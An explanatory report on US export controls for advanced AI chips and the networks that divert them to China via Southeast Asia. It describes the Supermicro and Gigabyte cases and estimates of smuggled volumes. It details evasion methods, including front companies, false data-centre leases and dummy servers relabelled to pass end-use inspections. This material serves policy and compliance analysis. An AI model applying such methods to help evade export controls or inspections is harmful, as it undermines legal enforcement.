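# Can country-wide export restrictions stop AI chip smuggling run from outside mainland China?

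## What is a country-wide chip restriction, and which gap is it meant to close?

A country-wide chip restriction requires a government licence for every shipment of certain advanced AI chips to a given country, whoever the buyer is, apart from stated exemptions. The United States has had one for China since October 2022 because, it says, advanced AI can serve military and intelligence purposes. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well. Its stated reason for adding these five is diversion, which means sending a chip to a place or user other than the one the buyer declared. Companies in such countries have bought chips lawfully and passed them on to Chinese buyers who could not lawfully buy them.

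In a recent example, a server rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in Shanghai after being shipped to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, had shipped it in late 2025. A year later Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched them to its Malaysian shipment, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It also said it had all the export permits it needed and an agreement with the customer barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

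Gigabyte did not say which government had issued the permits. They probably did not include a US licence, because the United States was not enforcing a general licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia at that time. Gigabyte has not named the customer either, so its ownership is unknown. If the buyer was what it appeared to be, the sale broke no US rule, and the offence came later, when someone sent the rack on to China. Malaysian law also treats bringing chips in differently from sending them out. The trade ministry says a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected diversion, may import AI chips without a permit, but anyone sending such chips out of Malaysia has needed one since July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

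### Why US law applies to a sale between Taiwan and Malaysia

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a stated recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. When a licence is required, the seller applies and BIS decides under a policy it has set in advance for that group of destinations. The policy may be to presume approval, presume denial, or judge case by case. When no licence is required, a seller shipping from the United States enters the code "NLR" ("no license required") in the export filing and can send the goods without an official's prior approval.

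These rules cover all goods of US origin, wherever they are, and certain goods that companies make abroad, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of its advanced ones manufactured in Taiwan, and these come under US law through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies the regulations to a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip. A chip remains covered when it is built into a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

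Jurisdiction then stays with the chip through later sales. Gigabyte's shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia was a re-export, the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the customer had sold the rack to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that would have been an in-country transfer. Sending it to Shanghai was another re-export. US rules can require a licence at each of these steps, but BIS warns that an item can fall under its regulations and still not need one. Whether it needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used.

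A control number identifies what the item is. The most important is 3A090, which covers the chips themselves. 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them, and entries ending in ".z" cover other equipment with the same chips inside. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. BIS set the threshold at 4,800 in 2022.

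That threshold originally came with a second condition, a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia designed two models for China, the A800 and H800, to stay just under that speed limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that BIS replaced this condition in 2023 with a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density limit can cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. According to Mondaq (2023), it was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

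### Four ways to decide which sales need a licence

Once an item is on the list, a rule still has to pick out the sales that need permission. US rules do this in four ways:

- By country. Any covered chip going to China needs a licence, whether the buyer is an arms manufacturer or a hospital.
- By headquarters. A covered chip needs a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company is caught even though the chips would go to Malaysia.
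- By named company. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and persons to whom exports need a licence that it usually refuses. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed and several related firms.
- By end use. A licence is needed if the seller knows that the item will serve a forbidden purpose. The rules of October 2022 did this for supercomputers in China, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*.

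Some of these rules are much harder for a seller to apply than others. The country is on the shipping papers and the Entity List is public, so a clerk can check both in minutes. Finding the ultimate parent means tracing ownership, sometimes through several jurisdictions. For end use, the seller mostly has to rely on what the buyer says they will do with the chips.

A list of names also goes out of date quickly. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reported that Gigabyte's Malaysian customer was not among the firms the United States had just listed. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reported that the United States listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its partly owned subsidiary in California, which changed its name to Aivres and kept buying from Nvidia.

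### What a seller has to know

End-use rules depend on the knowledge standard, the legal test of whether a seller knew, or had reason to know, that an item would go to a forbidden place, user or use. Knowledge here is broader than in everyday speech and includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen, in the wording quoted by NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. Authorities may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The export regulations have included this wording since 1996, and US anti-bribery law has used the same "high probability" test since 1988 for companies that pay bribes through agents.

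But under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, exporters need not verify what a customer tells them, or "go behind" it, unless there are "red flags" or the regulations expressly require it. Once a red flag comes up, they must look into it. Gigabyte says it requires its customers to give written assurances against diversion. Under this standard, such a promise protects the seller fairly well as long as nothing about the order looks odd. A competent intermediary (a company or broker that buys chips and passes them towards a forbidden buyer) will make sure the order looks normal.

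### Two meanings of "country-wide"

In one sense, the country-wide restriction is the licence requirement for chips sent to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong under these rules, so chips sent from Singapore to Hong Kong need a licence just as chips sent to Shanghai do. The requirement falls slightly short of a ban. BIS presumes it will deny licences for the most powerful chips, but since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

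The other sense is a licence requirement on a transit country, one through which chips pass on their way to China. This is the kind that matters most for smuggling run from abroad. BIS does not set out to keep all chips from Malaysia or Singapore. It wants to see who is buying before the goods leave, and it exempts US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The two kinds of restriction grew up together:

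- October 2022: BIS requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the requirement to more than 40 other countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and creates the headquarters rule. Both take effect on 17 November 2023. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are not on the list.
- January 2025: the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which makes the licence requirement worldwide.
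- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- November 2026: BIS formally withdraws the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for the five countries.

### Smuggling and remote access

The November 2026 rule also covers a separate practice, remote access, and its official title, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions only that, which has added to an old confusion between remote access and smuggling. In smuggling, the chips physically enter China. In remote access, they stay in a foreign data centre and a Chinese company uses them from elsewhere, usually over a network. Occasionally people carry the data to the chips by hand. In one case, four Chinese nationals flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data for an AI model, to use about 300 servers that their employer had rented in a Malaysian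 data centre. The servers held at most 2,400 chips, according to Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*.

Renting also differed from smuggling in its legal position. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this situation and questions why anyone would bother smuggling chips while renting looked legal, though it concedes that some diversion probably happened as well. Unlike smuggled chips, rented chips are still in the building when an inspector checks.

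A rental business gives a company an ordinary reason to import thousands of chips. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Megaspeed manages data-centre access for large Chinese technology firms, including Alibaba, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Who runs the networks

A smuggling network is run from outside mainland China when the people who buy, store and forward the chips work elsewhere, even if the final customer and the money are Chinese. A broker in Hong Kong counts, although the ban covers Hong Kong. Front companies set up to hide the real buyer also count, as do cloud firms that order chips for data centres and then forward them.

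Server resellers also belong here. Singapore prosecutors have charged a Chinese citizen who helped run two companies there. The case concerns the purchase of 917 servers from a local supplier, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal conduct by Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The last group is insiders at US suppliers, who can approve an order or choose not to examine it. Suppliers have drawn attention since allegations that intermediaries moved $2.5 billion worth of servers from the California manufacturer Super Micro to China, which Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions as background to the new rule.

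### The headquarters rule and the front company

Before November 2026, the headquarters rule was the main US protection against Chinese companies buying chips through Southeast Asia, but for about a year many in the trade were unsure whether it was in force. BIS had created the rule in November 2023 in one section of its regulations. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved it, for the most powerful chips, into another section as part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies could read this as suspending the headquarters rule too.

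On 31 May 2026, BIS rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce did not cover buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operated. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers containing the chips. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, while trade lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new curb, according to Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).

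It is unclear how many chips were bought in the meantime. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) repeats a figure of hundreds of thousands, which Reuters got from one unnamed person in the supply chain. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. Even if the figure is right, it is not a count of smuggled chips, because a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could have bought them without a licence and kept them in Malaysia.

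In November 2026 BIS went further and said that the headquarters rule had always covered sales made on behalf of a Chinese company, for instance when that company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out this reading, and National Law Review objects that it makes past rentals unlawful. The headquarters rule now covers front companies on paper, but in practice it mostly fails to catch them.

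Suppose a Malaysian citizen registers and fully owns a company in Kuala Lumpur, and orders servers with money from a customer in Shenzhen. The company is headquartered in Malaysia and has no parent company. On BIS's reading, the sale needs a licence because the real purchaser is Chinese. But the seller would first have to learn about the customer in Shenzhen, and it has no general duty to investigate if the order raises no red flags.

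Megaspeed's history suggests the limits of ownership checks. According to NDTV, Nvidia requires the server makers it supplies to show that Chinese nationals do not hold a majority stake in the end customer, and that the customer's company records go back three years. Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of a Shenzhen gaming firm's offshore arm. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman with Hong Kong residency, acquired and renamed it in 2023. In December 2025 Nvidia still described it as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, and said its own review had found no diversion, UA.News reports. That description may have been correct, but ownership records do not necessarily show whom a company is buying for.

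A licence requirement on a transit country is meant to close this gap. The front company in Kuala Lumpur is on no list, has no Chinese parent and has given the seller no cause for suspicion, so nobody applies for a licence under the other three kinds of rule. If the requirement covers all of Malaysia, the seller has to apply because the servers are going there, and BIS can ask who they are for before they ship.

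## How do networks outside mainland China get chips into China?

In most of the large schemes that have come to light, a company outside China orders servers and claims they are for its own data centre. It sends the manufacturer documents to support that claim, takes delivery, has the servers repacked and ships them to China. The first delivery can be made openly, because the network mainly has to hide who the servers are for.

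*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs, getting the goods out of port, and transshipment, or moving them through other countries to make them harder to trace. Harithas had hardly any court cases to work from in 2024, and so reasoned from weak points in the supply chain and from older kinds of contraband such as drugs and conflict diamonds. The first US conviction for diverting AI chips came in November 2025, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The study mostly concerns loose chips. As many as 609 of Nvidia's H100s would fit in one small freight box, and a smuggler might hide them in a bag of rice or a load of electronic waste.

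The larger cases since then involve whole servers, which are too big to hide in small packages. Customs officers at the port of origin can do little to stop them, because the papers list a permitted buyer in a permitted country and the servers are in fact going there. Most of the deception happens when the network buys the servers, and any customs evasion happens later, in the transit country.

### The Supermicro case and what has been proved

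The fullest public account of such a network comes from the prosecution of three men connected with the California server maker Supermicro. Federal prosecutors in New York unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each was charged with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and faced lesser charges of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

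Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm they call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, at the three men's direction. They allege a plan to divert billions of dollars' worth to China, and that at least $510 million worth was actually diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion in purchases as the value of what reached China.

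Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and his trial was set for 2 November 2026. Chang is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

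Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Prosecutors' claims about Liaw, Chang and Company-1 therefore remain accusations.

Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day of the arrests. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company too. Separately, Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips, and Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

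### Finding a buyer of record

A network first needs a buyer of record, a company that puts its name on the order and declares itself the end user. Harithas lists three kinds. A front company does some real business, a shell company exists mainly on paper, and a shelf company is one that somebody registered years ago and left dormant so that it would look established. Harithas thought even strict customer checks would often miss them, since a network can close one company and open another as soon as anyone becomes suspicious.

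Buyers that look more legitimate can place larger orders. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two routes for large-scale smuggling. Smugglers can use shell companies to buy fairly small lots from resellers in several countries, or they can set up a working cloud company that buys large volumes directly from server makers and sends on only some of the chips. The cloud company is much harder for a seller to catch because it has a real data centre to show visitors.

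Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that it is OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. If Company-1 is OBON, it had a good reason to buy servers, because it had announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia machines in a small Bangkok data centre as part of Thailand's national AI effort.

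In a separate case, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. They discussed Chinese chip prices in a group chat named "GPU Partnership" and drafted a message to recruit partners. One of them signed a certificate giving Thailand as the destination for 500 servers, but the deal fell through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips*. Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that the group had failed Nvidia's checks and never received any chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

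The buyer of record earns either a fee or the difference between the manufacturer's price and what the Chinese customer pays. Nobody outside the trade knows the usual margin. Harithas gives a hypothetical in which an H100 costing $40,000 sells for three times as much, a gain of $80,000 per chip. Actual orders suggest smaller margins. CNAS cites a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Even a gain of a few thousand dollars per chip would earn millions of dollars on an order of that size. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases together probably made about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

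### Placing the order

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China, then directed certain executives of Company-1 to place orders for servers. The group allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to decide where in China each batch would go and how many servers Company-1 should buy, a decision the customer makes in an ordinary sale.

The brokers connect Chinese firms that want chips with foreign companies willing to order them, which would otherwise have trouble finding each other. If one buyer of record attracts attention, the brokers can look for another. Bloomberg reports that prosecutors described a "rotating cast" of brokers in the Supermicro scheme.

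The reward for an insider at the manufacturer can simply be more sales. Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending June 2024, and at one point it was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts Company-1's share at one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. Relying on sellers to police their own buyers is a weakness because sellers have a reason to keep customers this large, although Supermicro's compliance staff did repeatedly question these orders.

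The payments also leave traces. Payments for Company-1's servers went through banks in New York, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In the Houston-area case, a shell company with almost no assets received more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with links to China. The seller usually sees only that the invoice has been paid, but a bank may notice that the customer's money comes from an unusual source.

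### Passing the seller's checks

A server maker can ask for company records, a signed promise not to resell, proof that the buyer has somewhere to install the machines, and a visit to see them. The network has to satisfy each request. In the Supermicro case, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and messages to make Company-1 look like the end user.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious in 2024 because Company-1's purchases were growing so fast. That October they audited Company-1 and paused shipments to it. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. According to Nonpro Archive's summary, Liaw and Chang worked to get such holds removed. Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor, agreed with Company-1's executives on who would get access to what, and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

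Data centre space is one of the harder things for a front company to fake. At $50,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy around 50,000 chips, which is too many to run in a small data centre. A seller can check a buyer's capacity by asking for the data centre's address and finding out how much electricity the building gets, without having to trace the buyer's ownership through several jurisdictions.

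The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China left in the weeks around the end of Supermicro's April hold. Import records reviewed by Bloomberg show that OBON's purchases rose steeply in April and May 2025, just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required US permits for Thailand. OBON appears to have rushed to beat that deadline, though the end of the hold could also explain some of the increase.

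Later that summer the compliance team ordered another review. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. According to Bloomberg's report on the indictment, Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the August visit. Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors filed charges the following March.

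In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse before the inspectors came. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer about the servers supposedly in storage.

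Dummy servers with the right stickers will pass an inspection that only counts boxes and records serial numbers. But they will not start up, so an inspector who had plugged in a few at random would have discovered the trick within minutes. Inspectors will find it harder to insist on this test when the buyer says the servers are in storage until a data centre is finished.

### The warehouse and the freight forwarder

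Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the case in the United States. They went to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say Company-1 then used a shipping and logistics company to move them from Supermicro's packaging into unmarked boxes for the trip to China.

A freight forwarder is paid to ship and handle goods and arrange the paperwork for other companies, and it can do this without knowing what the customer intends. But a request to move new servers from the maker's boxes into plain ones ought to seem suspicious. Warehouse staff are also among the few people outside the network who may see both the original label and the new address. Sometimes a forwarder is more deeply involved. A logistics company in Hong Kong provided part of the money for the Houston-area scheme.

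The manufacturer knows little about what happens to its machines after they reach the customer. It has a delivery receipt and a signed promise. To learn more, it has to send someone to check or have the machines report their location, a capability that CNAS recommends chip designers provide through software.

### Crossing into China

Someone then has to export the goods from the transit country and import them into Hong Kong or the mainland. Customs officers open only a small share of shipments and rely heavily on the declared description and tariff code, a standard number for the type of goods. CNAS found that Chinese sellers had told reporters about relabelling shipments as tea or toys. In the Houston-area case, the paperwork listed items such as "adapter modules".

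Harithas rated bribery of customs officers as hard to detect and expected smugglers to try it where pay is low. By the study's figures, a customs inspector earns about $778 a month in Malaysia and $2,415 in Singapore. The concern is reasonable, but the Justice Department's account of the Supermicro scheme does not mention a bribed customs officer, and the smugglers may have needed only plain boxes and false papers.

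Some shippers do not hide the chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so any official could have read the description. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of about $268,000 each. The servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted in about three weeks were worth 38 times that total. Larger consignments probably travel under vaguer descriptions, or by routes whose records C4ADS did not search.

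Harithas argued that investigators had little hope of tracing the route of goods that had left the port of origin and entered a transshipment network, and recommended stopping them before that. This still seems right for recovering the goods. But the makers of these systems record each one's serial number and customer, so investigators can trace a machine found in China back to its sale even if nobody can reconstruct its route.

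### The Gigabyte rack

A Gigabyte GB300 NVL72 rack sold to a Malaysian customer was identified in Shanghai from serial numbers in financing papers. Gigabyte says it lawfully supplied the rack as a sample unit, The Rakyat Post reports. The rack ended up in the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former owner. A local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged it as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, according to Newsbricks.

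Gigabyte says it followed the rules, citing its export permits and the customer's agreement not to resell. It also says it tells customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. All of this could be true. Nothing public suggests that anyone at Gigabyte helped with the smuggling, whereas prosecutors in the Supermicro case accuse two senior people at the manufacturer. The agreement gives Gigabyte grounds to cut the customer off or sue, but only after it learns of the breach, and in this case it learned from journalists.

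The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments after the rack. The company has now demanded an explanation and says it will stop supplying the customer if it confirms a breach. It also plans to check more closely where its buyers come from and who their shareholders are. As of 30 November 2026, neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte about the matter.

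Little is known about how the rack got from Gigabyte's Malaysian customer to China. Gigabyte has declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Bloomberg's reporting did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. The customer may have sold the rack into China itself or sold it to someone else who did. Sellers also have less reason to look closely at an order as small as a sample unit.

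### Why whole servers move, and not loose chips

These networks conceal who owns the hardware and where it is going, so they can ship even large systems through freight companies, which move heavy industrial equipment every day. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier argued that the size and weight of a GB300 NVL72 would make it difficult to smuggle. The version that ASUS (2025) sells fills a rack more than two metres tall, but size is a problem mainly for smugglers who have to hide the rack itself.

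Smugglers have practical reasons to leave the machines intact. Nvidia sells through distributors, resellers and server makers, so a front company that orders from Supermicro or Gigabyte receives finished servers. The newest systems are also worth much less in pieces. ASUS describes a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in 18 trays, nine more trays of switches that connect the AI chips so they can work on one task, and liquid cooling throughout. A Chinese buyer who received only the chips would have to find or build everything else.

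Whole servers also fit the cover story, because a cloud company has an obvious reason to import them and would have trouble explaining a crate of bare processors.

Smugglers still move smaller quantities as separate cards, which a buyer can plug into an existing server. CNAS found sellers in China offering both servers and cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and about 400 for cards, although CNAS warns that the sellers' numbers are probably unreliable.

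### Selling the chips inside China

Once the servers are in China, the secrecy largely stops. The licence requirement is American law, and China has no equivalent law against selling Nvidia's chips. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a smuggled server to a local start-up may be breaking US rules on in-country transfers, but Chinese police do not enforce those rules. Chinese law does require importers to declare their goods at the border. Harithas recounts that in March 2023 customs officers at the crossing from Macau caught a man with 239 computer processors wrapped around his stomach and legs. They confiscated the processors because he was sneaking them in, not because of US export controls.

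Sellers in China can advertise export-controlled chips. In a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS found 132 listings for chips under US export controls, many with photographs. Resellers and start-ups in China have told reporters that the chips are easy to get. Most of the sellers interviewed said they dealt with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Resellers earn a mark-up on each sale and take little legal risk in China, as long as they keep their money and travel out of reach of US authorities.

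Buyers are fairly open too. C4ADS found in government records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese parent of one official Nvidia partner disclosed to Beijing that it had acquired Supermicro servers containing banned chips. A company that pledges a server as security for a loan, as Shanghai Shuoyao did, has to tell the bank exactly which machine it is. Chinese central bank records list up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang used to raise money. Much of that equipment was at the data centre where Gigabyte's rack turned up.

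## How many chips are smuggled, and how sure are the estimates?

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the older A100 as about a third of one, so the number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 466,000 chips.

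If the central figure is right, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, they would have made up most of China's AI computing power.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but Epoch AI has estimated the total in two ways from indictments and news reports. The diversion estimate covers chips that leave legal supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate covers chips that dealers sell inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. For each estimate, Epoch AI ran simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for every uncertain input, producing a range of possible totals.

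### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion-based estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents: the Supermicro servers (141,000) and the chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed (111,000).

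Epoch AI then discounts the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that 50–100% of the Supermicro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's missing chips got there. It also assumes the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate.

The last step is to increase the estimate to account for undetected smuggling. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, the true total is four times what they found.

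A rough version of the sum can be done by hand. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add 30,000, which makes 191,000. The 80% accuracy discount cuts this to 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
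| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation of this route gave a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives results close to both ends of that interval, so most of the estimate's width comes from uncertainty about that rate.

The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate for AI chips is 15% or 50%. The report also gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Using 60% instead of 80% hardly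 changes the high end of the estimate, but it raises the low end of the hand calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

Cases that came out later confirm that the list was incomplete. On 1 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, who allegedly helped send servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Epoch AI's list, published five months earlier, does not include him. Luck also affects which cases are found. Taiwanese authorities discovered the B300 scheme in Taiwan while investigating drug smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

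This method does not handle new cases well. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), two people who know Alice Huang say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If none do, and most are H100s and H200s, as Tom's Hardware reports, this allegation would nearly double the number of chips on Epoch AI's list. Dividing that larger number by the same 25% detection rate would add several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to the estimated total. But finding that many more chips would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of the smuggling than assumed, so the rate should rise too, by an amount that is again a guess.

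### From dealers in China to a total

Estimates based on resale multiply the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online, and it had direct contact with 25 of them. From this, CNAS assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers. Epoch AI used the same range for 2024 and a wider one, 20 to 200, for 2025, when reporters published less about dealer numbers.

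Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. CNAS found that news reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, but some described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. It used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year, and Epoch AI used the same range for most of the period. For April to July 2025, when the United States had also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, Epoch AI allowed for higher sales per dealer. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months.

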